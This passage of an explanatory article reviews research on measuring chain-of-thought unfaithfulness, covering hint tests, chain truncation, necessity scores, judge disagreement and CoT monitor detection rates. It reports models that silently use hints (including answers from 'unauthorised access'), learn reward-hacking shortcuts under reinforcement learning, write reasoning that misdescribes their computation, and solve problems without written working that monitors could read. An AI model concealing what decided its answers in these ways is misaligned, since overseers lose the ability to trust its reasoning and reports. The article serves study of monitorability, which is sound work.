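| Miracle Steps | 21 | Its equation gives x = −827, and the next line says x = 73, which is correct |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | It gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |

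These flaws differ greatly in seriousness. The most common type includes dividing by x without comment, which plenty of competent people do. An irrelevant error can appear in an otherwise good solution, but in the probability example the method was wrong and the answer was correct only by luck.

The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but it isn't obvious which errors count as minor. One of the paper's examples of a flawed solution estimates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318, when the true value is 3.847. The question needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 in both cases.

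*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning chains that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in exploratory reasoning or was fixed before the conclusion. In seven, it concerned a supplementary claim, and in another seven, it was a slip in numbers or algebra that didn't change the conclusion. Only the remaining two chains failed to give a valid argument for the answer. A judge that rejects any chain with an error would therefore report a rejection rate twelve times as high as one that rejects only those two.

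The total can also hide a change in the kind of mistake. *Curing Miracle Steps* trained a reward model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against a problem-specific marking scheme. Reinforcement learning with this reward produced 50 Miracle Steps, compared with 175 when only final answers were rewarded. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, so counting them alone would make the reasoning look worse. The paper attributes this rise to more detailed solutions, which have more opportunities for error.

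### Do the jumps come from memory?

To find out whether the model already had the answers it reached through Miracle Steps, the researchers made it respond without writing any reasoning and used beam search, a method for finding likely outputs, to list 64 candidates for each problem. The correct answer was on the list for 83% of the problems where the solution had a Miracle Step and 63% of those where it had other flaws.

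They argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve at a glance and the answers too varied for blind guessing. They conclude that the model probably memorised some answers during pretraining, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

The test is rather generous, since the model gets 64 tries. One of the AIME problems is to count the whole numbers up to 2024 that have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 675 and 506, which are about a half, a third and a quarter of 2024, as well as 807, 808, 809 and 810. These look more like estimates than recall. The gap between 83% and 63% may also amount to only about four cases, if the researchers used only the 21 Miracle Steps in the table. A better test of memorisation would compare problems published before and after the model's training data was collected.

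### An invalid chain can still be faithful

The text in the example above doesn't explain where the 73 came from, so a Miracle Step is decent evidence that reasoning is unfaithful as well as invalid. Most of the other types of flaw aren't decent evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model tested three cases and assumed that the rule always holds, a chain of thought describing those steps is invalid but faithful. Only 21 of the 131 flaws were Miracle Steps, so most of the flaws found in this model with the validity criterion could be accurate reports of poor reasoning.

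Unfaithful chains also pass the criterion if their mathematics is sound, like the recalled and copied ones in the triangle example. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) separates the two problems with one label for lucky guesses and another for reasoning that the model seems to have made up after choosing its answer. But the second label applies only when the reasoning both looks reverse-engineered and fails to support the conclusion, so a model that justified a memorised answer well would receive neither label.

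The rate under the validity criterion is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the reasoning is unfaithful. A high rate means that accuracy overstates how often the model can produce a sound solution. This matters to a student learning the method, and to a developer who trains a model on its own correct answers, since checking the answers automatically won't remove the bad solutions. The rate doesn't show why the answers were right. The model may have been lucky, made a mistake that didn't matter, or used a computation that it never wrote down. Only the last makes the chain unfaithful, and detecting it usually requires changing the chain and seeing what happens to the answer.

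## How often would the model have given the same correct answer without its reasoning?

If a model would have given the same answer without its chain of thought, the answer did not depend on the chain. Researchers who apply the dependence criterion test this by deleting or altering the chain and having the model answer again.

### Four ways to alter a chain

The best-known versions of this test date from 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning chains of a 175-billion-parameter assistant in four ways. They illustrate the method with a chain that calculates 5! (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) and ends in 120.

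| Change | What the model sees before answering | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | Only the first line, 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | 50 |
| Insert a mistake | A chain that puts the product at 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | The same steps in other words | 120 |
| Replace with filler | Rows of dots | 100 |

This imaginary model's answer changes when the content of its chain changes but not when only the wording does, so the model relies on its chain. The first two changes directly test whether the answer depends on the chain. The other two test whether a chain helps for some reason other than its visible content, such as a code hidden in the wording or the extra computation that more tokens allow. In the real experiments, dots didn't raise accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals.

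Inserting a mistake into the chain of thought can give a misleading result. In one test question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what share of the population owns at least four. The correct option is 7.2%. A second model changed the 24% in the chain to 20%. The first model continued from there to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, so the chain had an influence. But if the model had corrected the mistake, it would have answered 7.2%, and the test would have wrongly counted it as not using the chain.

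### Cutting a ten-step chain

Suppose a model solves the triangle problem in ten steps. Step 1 gives the hypotenuse as √(5² + 12²), step 2 works out that 5² + 12² = 169, and step 3 that √169 = 13. Steps 4 to 6 add the three sides to get 30, steps 7 to 9 check the result, and step 10 states the answer. An experimenter removes the whole chain and forces the model to answer, then restores one step at a time:

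| Steps kept | Forced answer | Same as with the full chain? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | No |
| 1 | 32 | No |
| 2 | 29 | No |
| 3 | 30 | Yes |
| 4 to 9 | 30 each time | Yes |

The answer is fixed at step 3, because once the model has the 13, it can do the addition without writing it out. Three of the ten shortened chains gave a different answer, so the chain's dependence score is 0.3. A recalled answer would score 0, since the model would give 30 without any steps. A chain that led to the answer only at its last step would score 1.

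Lanham and colleagues calculated much the same thing for whole sets of questions. They plotted how often a shortened chain led to the same answer as the full chain against how much of the chain was left, and measured the area above the curve. The area was 0.44 on the algebra questions in AQuA, but only 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The chains were short, averaging four sentences. When they inserted mistakes into the chains instead, the eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order.

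A chain of thought can change many answers without improving accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the area was 0.26, the second highest, but accuracy was 43% with a chain and 42% without. The chains must have changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as they changed wrong answers to right ones.

Cutting a chain short can also make it look more important than it was, because the model may answer wrongly when the text stops abruptly, even if it didn't need the missing steps.

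### From a score to a rate

An average score of 0.44 is not an unfaithfulness rate. It could mean that 44% of the chains scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that every chain scored 0.44. To get a rate, one has to keep only the correct answers, choose a threshold and count the chains that score below it. Here are the results for two imaginary models with 100 correct answers each:

| A chain fails if it scores below | Model A | Model B |
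|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 more than triples Model A's rate. It also changes which model looks better, because Model B has few chains that score near zero but many that score between 0.2 and 0.3. The ten-step triangle chain passes at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.5, and we can't tell from the chain which verdict is right.

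The least arbitrary test is to remove the whole chain of reasoning and check whether the answer stays the same. The unfaithfulness rate is then the share of correct answers that the model would have given anyway. Published accuracy figures put limits on this rate. Lanham's team measured an accuracy of 96% on ARC Easy both with and without a chain. The model therefore got at least 92% of the questions right both ways, which means that at least 92 out of every 96 correct answers, or 96%, would have been correct without the chain. On AQuA, accuracy was 43% with a chain and 28% without, so the rate can't be higher than 28 out of 43, or 65%, and may be much lower.

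### Models that don't need the chain

Under this criterion, a model can look less faithful simply because it is better at answering questions. Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Larger models changed their answers more often up to 13 billion parameters, and less often beyond that. The researchers interpreted this decline as less faithful reasoning.

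Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. The measure, which covers right and wrong answers alike, is:

S = questions with the same answer with and without a chain / all questions

They noticed that weak models can get a high S by favouring one letter. A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question may pick the same letter with or without a chain. Counting only correct answers doesn't solve the problem. In the version of TruthfulQA they used, the correct option is always A, so a model that always picks A would get every question right without needing its chain.

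They corrected for this by asking each question again without a chain of thought and with the options in a different order. N is the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter as before, and the normalised score is S/N.

With four options, a model that always picks A has S = 1 and N = 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that picks at random has S = 0.25 and N = 0.25, so it also scores 1. A model that always answers correctly has S = 1, but the correct option keeps its letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25 and the score is 4. Because the normalised score can exceed 1, it isn't a proportion.

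Bentham and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and the original measure (R² = 0.025), but a strong one between accuracy and the normalised measure (R² = 0.74). They concluded that the measure may be too closely tied to accuracy to be very informative about faithfulness. The simple cases suggest that the normalisation creates part of this correlation, since N falls as a model gets better at answering without a chain of thought. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the normalisation. If training teaches a model to answer more questions without a chain of thought, fewer of its correct answers will depend on one, even if its chains describe its computations as accurately as before.

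Models have become much better at reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, are better at it, and some changes in architecture also help. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything.

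The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working, and published the results with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes. (Both times are estimates of difficulty.)

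A strong student needs far less than 40 minutes for a grade-school word problem from GSM8K, so a model with this ability would probably solve most of GSM8K without a chain. Nearly all of its correct answers would then fail the dependence criterion, even if the chain accurately described its reasoning. Using only questions that the model can't answer without the chain wouldn't help, because every correct answer would then depend on the chain and the rate of unfaithfulness would be zero by construction. To learn anything about faithfulness on those questions, researchers have to find out which parts of the chain the model uses.

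### Testing parts of the chain

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write a long draft, often with several attempts at a solution, before a separate final response. They inserted a false step into the draft and let the model continue. In one version, the false step restated the multiple-choice options with the labels shifted by one, so the text of option A appeared under B.

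A model passes if it points out the mistake and keeps its conclusion, or if it accepts the new labels and changes its conclusion to match. It fails if, for example, it accepts the new labels but still concludes with the old letter. This avoids the problem with Lanham's inserted mistakes, because a model that catches the error gets credit.

When six open models continued their own drafts, they passed 46% to 61% of the tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 52% to 69% on a set of factual questions. They usually did better when the false step was phrased as a reconsideration of the problem. For example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 passed the label test on GPQA 67% of the time when the step was phrased this way, but 48% of the time when it was phrased as ordinary forward reasoning. Models seem more likely to overlook a step that isn't phrased as a change of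 direction.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the draft. The models often reasoned further in the final response and gave an answer that disagreed with the altered draft. So even a draft whose steps all build on each other may not determine the answer.

Another approach is to track how sure the model is as it writes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured after each step how far the model's probabilities had concentrated on a particular answer. They wanted to detect shortcuts, such as answers that were right when the prompt contained a hint and wrong when it didn't. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics questions whose index numbers were also their answers, and the model learned to exploit this.

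Chains that relied on shortcuts tended to show high confidence from the start, whereas confidence grew gradually in the others. The researchers summarised the difference as an AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut chain gets a more suspicious score than a random faithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.87 with the index numbers and 0.78 when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the right answer. It was only 0.64 on code questions with the professor's hint.

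High confidence at the start doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, because a model that knows the 5-12-13 triangle by heart would also be confident from the first word. Zhang and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from reasoning that is merely redundant, and they chose challenging mathematics questions, on which a model is less likely to know the answer in advance. On easy questions, the same score would probably flag many answers that the model already knew.

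### Why one study found such large differences

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the chain at a time. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They also showed the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that were enough to recover the answer "sufficiency". The table gives some of their results on GSM8K and on SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

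| Model | Paper's description | Necessity, GSM8K | Necessity, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Trained with reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Trained with reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinks, but without such training | 15.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 8.8% | 0.1% | 98.2% |
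| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 3.6% | 10.8% | 96.7% |

The paper concludes, on weak evidence, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps, and that most other leading models write steps that don't affect their answers.

A model may still need its chain when necessity is low. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K was 55 percentage points higher with a chain than without, so at least 55% of its correct answers needed one. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding", and say that the structure of such a chain helps while its content doesn't. But chains also repeat information. If we delete step 3 of the triangle chain, where the 13 first appears, the 13 is still in the addition at step 6, so the model can carry on as before. It would fail if both were missing.

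The o4-mini figures have a different problem. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so a model that saw one useless sentence and guessed at random would recover the original answer about half the time. o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time, probably because many of its replies contained no usable answer. Those replies would count as changed answers, which would also inflate its necessity score.

Kimi-K2.5's results are similarly puzzling. Basu and Chakraborty report that it scored 3% on SST-2 when they asked for an answer without a chain of thought. In a follow-up test, it scored 0% with each of three prompts, one of which repeated the original wording. Blind guessing would have scored about 50%, so these results don't prove, as Basu and Chakraborty claim, that the model can't answer without reasoning step by step.

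The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Models from different companies differ in size, pretraining data, architecture and writing style, and any of these could affect how much a deleted sentence matters. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning, and that they classified the model by its behaviour. Grok-4 therefore can't count as evidence that models without this training behave differently. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a doubtful example too, because Xiong and colleagues describe the R1 model of that size as distilled, meaning it learned by imitating the full R1's outputs.

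Testing one model before and after a stage of training is more informative. Skywork's OR1 is the same 32-billion-parameter R1 model after further RLVR, so the two share their pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. In Xiong's tests of false steps, with each model continuing its own drafts, the pass rate fell from 61.0% to 56.5% on GPQA and from 68.4% to 68.0% on the factual questions. These are pass rates for altered drafts, not shares of correct answers, and one pair of models can't show what RLVR does in general.

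### An unneeded chain may still be accurate

The main objection to the dependence criterion is that a model may describe its computation correctly in a chain it doesn't need. Suppose it works out the 13 and then the 30 internally before it writes a word, and then writes down exactly those steps. It would still answer 30 if we deleted the chain, so the chain fails the criterion even though it is accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can still be faithful. The rate under this criterion could therefore be far higher than the share of correct answers whose chains misdescribe what the model did, especially for a strong model on easy questions.

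If a correct answer fails the dependence criterion, its chain of thought might still be accurate, but the answer's correctness doesn't help us decide whether it is. When an answer does depend on the steps, a false step will often lead to a wrong answer, so a right answer is some evidence that the steps reflect what the model did. Without that dependence, the model could have described a method it didn't use and still been right. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added 36 and 59 by one method and then described another.

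The criterion also doesn't identify where the answer came from. In the triangle example, the model would give the same answer without the chain whether it recalled the answer or copied it from a note in the prompt.

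## How often does the reasoning leave out what decided the answer?

To tell a copied answer from a recalled one, researchers need to know what influenced the model. Under the disclosure criterion, they then check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence. They rarely know what influenced the answer to an ordinary question, so they usually introduce an influence themselves.

### The hint test

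*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, describes the best-known version of the hint test. The researchers used multiple-choice questions, looked only at cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or made-up metadata that listed the answer. Others were meant to be more worrying. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and let it decide whether to use that answer.

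On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so their chains of thought failed the criterion in 75% and 61% of the counted cases. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint more often than R1, at 41% compared with 19%.

Some of the counted switches have nothing to do with the hint, because a model that answers the same question twice may simply change its mind. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that Chen's team corrected for this by assuming that a random switch is equally likely to land on any option. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and q the share on which it switches to some other option. With n options, there are n − 2 others, so random switches to the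 hinted option should occur on about q/(n − 2) of the questions. The share of counted switches that the hint explains is then:

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

The corrected rate is the raw mention rate divided by α. For example, suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to the other two options 10 times in total. About five of the 40 switches are random, so α is 35/40. If 10 of the 40 chains mention the hint, the raw rate is 25% and the corrected rate is 10/35, or 29%.

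METR objects that a model may have ruled out some of the options. If it is choosing between two answers and the hint points to one of them, nearly all its random switches will go to the hinted option. Hardly any will go to other options, so q will be close to zero and the correction will remove almost nothing.

The result also depends on whether the judge reads the model's draft or its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the draft acknowledged the hint but the visible answer didn't. The omission rate is 12% when measured in the drafts and 67% when measured in the visible answers.

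### Most of the counted answers are wrong

Chen's team averaged results across correct and incorrect hints, so the mention rates don't describe correct answers alone. Other tests exclude correct answers entirely. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method, takes questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, and counts only the cases in which the model switches to that answer.

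The reason for this design is that if a model abandons a right answer for the particular wrong one that the hint suggests, the hint is very likely the cause. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the planted answer by chance.

A model may mention correct hints less often than wrong ones, because a correct hint may leave nothing to explain. A wrong hint conflicts with the answer the model works out without it, and the model may mention the hint in its reasoning while resolving the conflict.

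The denominator of the mention rate also excludes questions where the hint didn't change the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models and found that hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. A mention rate of 25% is therefore calculated from a minority of a model's answers, even in an experiment designed to influence them.

### What a test with correct hints would have to separate

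When the hint is correct, the model reaches some right answers because of it and would have reached others anyway. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is unfaithful in the first case but may be faithful in the second.

Suppose a model answers the triangle question correctly in 60 of 100 samples without the note and in 95 of 100 with it. At least 35 of the 95 correct answers are due to the note, and the model may have copied some of the other 60 too. If 10 of the 95 chains mention the note, then the model copied at least 25 correct answers (26%) without mentioning it. If it copied all 95, the number it copied without mentioning the note is 85 (89%). The true unfaithfulness rate could be anywhere between 26% and 89%.

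Comparing a single answer given with the hint to a single answer given without it isn't enough to tell whether the model copied the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) assumes the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. METR points out that models aren't deterministic in practice, even at a temperature of zero, and that inserting any text could change a guess.

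A model's answers can often change at random between runs. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions from GPQA, without any clue. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 (31%) right the second time. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave Claude correct clues to questions it had got wrong once, and attributed every newly correct answer to the clue. Claude probably reached some of those answers without using the clue, so its reasoning had no use of the clue to disclose.

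To avoid this, METR built a set of 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems that it failed in all of 10 attempts, then supplied a clue to the correct answer. Almost every correct answer must then come from the clue, so the share of chains that don't mention it is a share of correct answers. (The filter isn't perfect, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.)

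This method only works on questions the model can't solve, so it can't measure how often the model uses a hint without mentioning it when it could have worked out the answer itself. That case matters most for the model's ordinary correct answers.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for undisclosed influences without adding any to the prompts. In their paired comparison questions, a model that answers No to both versions may be biased towards No on that type of question. The model never mentions such a bias in its chain of thought, and instead gives reasons based on geography or dates.

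A model might also contradict itself because the wording affects which facts it recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs (52%, the median across eight models), the model gave inconsistent facts but kept the same line of argument, which fits either explanation. In a median of 18% of pairs, it used consistent facts but argued differently, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers also trained simple predictors on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, recorded before it began to reason. The best of these explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model answered Yes to different types of question. This suggests that the model already leans toward an answer before it starts reasoning, although the researchers picked the best result from many layers and positions.

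Chance could also produce contradictory pairs, since there were only 10 responses to each question. For the eight models with the lowest rates, Arcuschin and colleagues drew 100 responses to each question in the flagged pairs and applied the same rules. On average, 77% of the pairs stayed flagged. This average weights each model equally, even though one had only two flagged pairs, both of which stayed flagged. Pooling all the pairs gives about 70%.

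Most of the contradictions are therefore stable. But the check doesn't show that the original rates were a quarter too high, because the researchers didn't resample pairs that narrowly missed the threshold, and some of those would presumably have crossed it with more responses.

Ambiguous questions could account for much of what the test found in the models with the lowest rates. One annotator judged about 2% of the question pairs in the final set to be ambiguous, and a second put the figure at 1.5%. That is small compared with GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%, but nine of the 16 models had rates below 2%.

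A model can also get a low rate of unfaithful pairs by not answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one unclear answer or refusal on 27% of the questions with a small thinking budget and on 6.5% with a large one. Its rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25% with the larger budget, and the researchers found that it sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or No where it had previously declined to answer.

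### Shortcuts in correct solutions

The same paper also measures something much closer to the unfaithfulness rate. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, after removing problems with easily guessed answers. In the responses with correct answers, they looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", which are clearly illogical steps that help the model reach its answer and are never identified as illogical in the chain of thought.

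One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried only one combination of a, b and c, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but its written reasoning contains no such examination.

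A language model checked each step against eight yes-or-no questions, and a person reviewed every solution that it flagged. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |

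The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds. Nobody reviewed the solutions that the judge passed, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged far more solutions from the two versions of Claude (24 of the 69 and 26 of the 114), though those counts appear to come before any human review. The thinking models also solved more problems, so the rates within each pair of models cover different sets of questions.

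These are shares of correct answers, but the criterion mixes whether a step is valid with whether the model admits the flaw, and a model that makes an honest mistake won't admit it either. To see whether the models could recognise the bad steps, the researchers had them judge their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. It also found such a step in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, which weakens the evidence that it was aware of the bad steps.

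The shortcuts recur on the same problems. When the researchers sampled two new solutions to each of the 13 problems, 17 of the 26 solutions contained a shortcut, and only five of those 17 reached the right answer. Counting only correct answers therefore leaves out most of the shortcuts, at least on these problems.

### Is an omission unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many components, so compressing it into a sequence of sentences must leave something out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the computation accurately.

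They reason that if omission is a matter of selection, sampling more chains should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They sampled 128 chains per question from three small models and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. They then calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint, using the Pass@K formula with mentions in place of correct answers. With the professor's hint, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option.

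Faithful@k can be high even when most chains omit the hint. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it, even though 87% of chains omit it on average. The metric shows that the model can mention the hint, but the unfaithfulness rate depends on how often it does.

Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the omission to tight token limits, but they varied the number of samples, not the length of the chains. Anthropic reports that, on average, chains omitting the hint were substantially longer than those mentioning it, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for the models in that study.

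Another experiment in the paper supports the narrower claim that a chain can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers took chains that the models had written with a hint in the prompt and attached them to the original prompt, without the hint. This raised the probability of the hinted answer, so the chains influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. But a persuasive rationalisation would have the same effect, because reading an argument for option C makes a model more likely to choose C. A chain can therefore pass on the hint's influence and still mislead the reader about where its argument came from.

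The incompleteness objection is strongest when a chain leaves out a minor influence. But in the hint test, the hint changed the answer, so a reader who wants to know why the model chose C needs to know about it. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that a chain is unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

### Detecting a clue that the chain doesn't mention

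A reader might be able to tell that a model used a clue even if its reasoning never mentions it. METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, using OpenAI's o3 as a detector. The detector was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt with the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases in which there was no clue. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clues were so simple that the models often didn't mention them.

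These conditions probably helped the detector. The model couldn't solve the problems in the clue cases but could solve the easier ones in the comparison cases. On a hard problem with a whole-number answer, a chain that arrives at 4056 without deriving it looks suspicious. It should be easier to write a plausible argument for one of four options. The researchers also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. They acknowledge that this prompt made some chains look odd.

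An accurate detector can also raise mostly false alarms when clue use is rare. If one answer in 100 relied on a clue, a detector with these error rates would flag about five in 100, and four of those five would be false alarms.

METR also used clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning. For these, METR counted a chain as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in decoding it. Among 21,272 outputs, only three plausibly did neither. Under this relaxed definition, a chain that works through the clue's arithmetic counts as faithful even if it falsely attributes the numbers to a dream.

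Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared simple and complex hints on eleven models. The simple hint listed a wrong answer in metadata. A complex hint gave a rule such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters standing for numbers. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted option is C. Their measure was:

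Δ = share of questions on which the model follows the hint without disclosing it − share on which it picks that option with no hint

With simple hints, Δ was positive for every model, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, but was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B. It was 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, but the researchers tested that model with a different kind of complex hint.

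Part of this drop may come from a change in the criterion. A chain had to refer to the supplied answer to count as disclosing a simple hint, but only had to carry out the calculation to count as disclosing a complex one. But most models also followed complex hints much less often, whether or not they disclosed them, so the change in criterion can't explain the whole result. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. It often followed complex hints and almost always showed the calculation.

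The choice of questions also affects how often a model follows hints. For each model, Dhoot and colleagues kept 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. When they removed this filter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it followed complex hints about twice as often, while its response to simple hints hardly changed. A model seems more likely to work through a complex hint when it can't answer the question itself. So without the filter, a model could follow fewer hints after training just because it had learned to answer more of the questions.

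## How much does the number change with the criterion and the judge?

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three automatic judges to assess 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open models. In every case the model had switched to the answer suggested by a hint, and the chain passed if the judge found that it acknowledged the hint.

A keyword search classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. A pipeline that ran a keyword search and sent any chain without a match to a panel of three language models classified 82.6% as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% as faithful. The share of unfaithful chains is therefore about 26%, 17% or 30%, depending on the judge. None of these figures is a share of correct answers, because all the hints pointed to wrong answers, but a judge of correct answers would face the same difficulties.

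### Where the judges disagree

The differences are much larger for some types of hint than for others:

| Hint | Chains | Pipeline passed | Sonnet passed | Only pipeline passed | Only Sonnet passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata with an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
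| The answer a grading program expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the professor hints, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. Two judges who passed 97.3% and 53.9% of chains at random would agree 53.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

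The pipeline passed 883 chains that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only two that the pipeline failed. The low kappa therefore seems to reflect the pipeline's looser standard rather than random disagreement. Given how often each judge passed chains, kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.064.

For the grading hints, by contrast, the two judges' pass rates are within three points of each other and kappa is at its highest. The judges still disagreed on 543 chains (19%), but those disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the pass rates.

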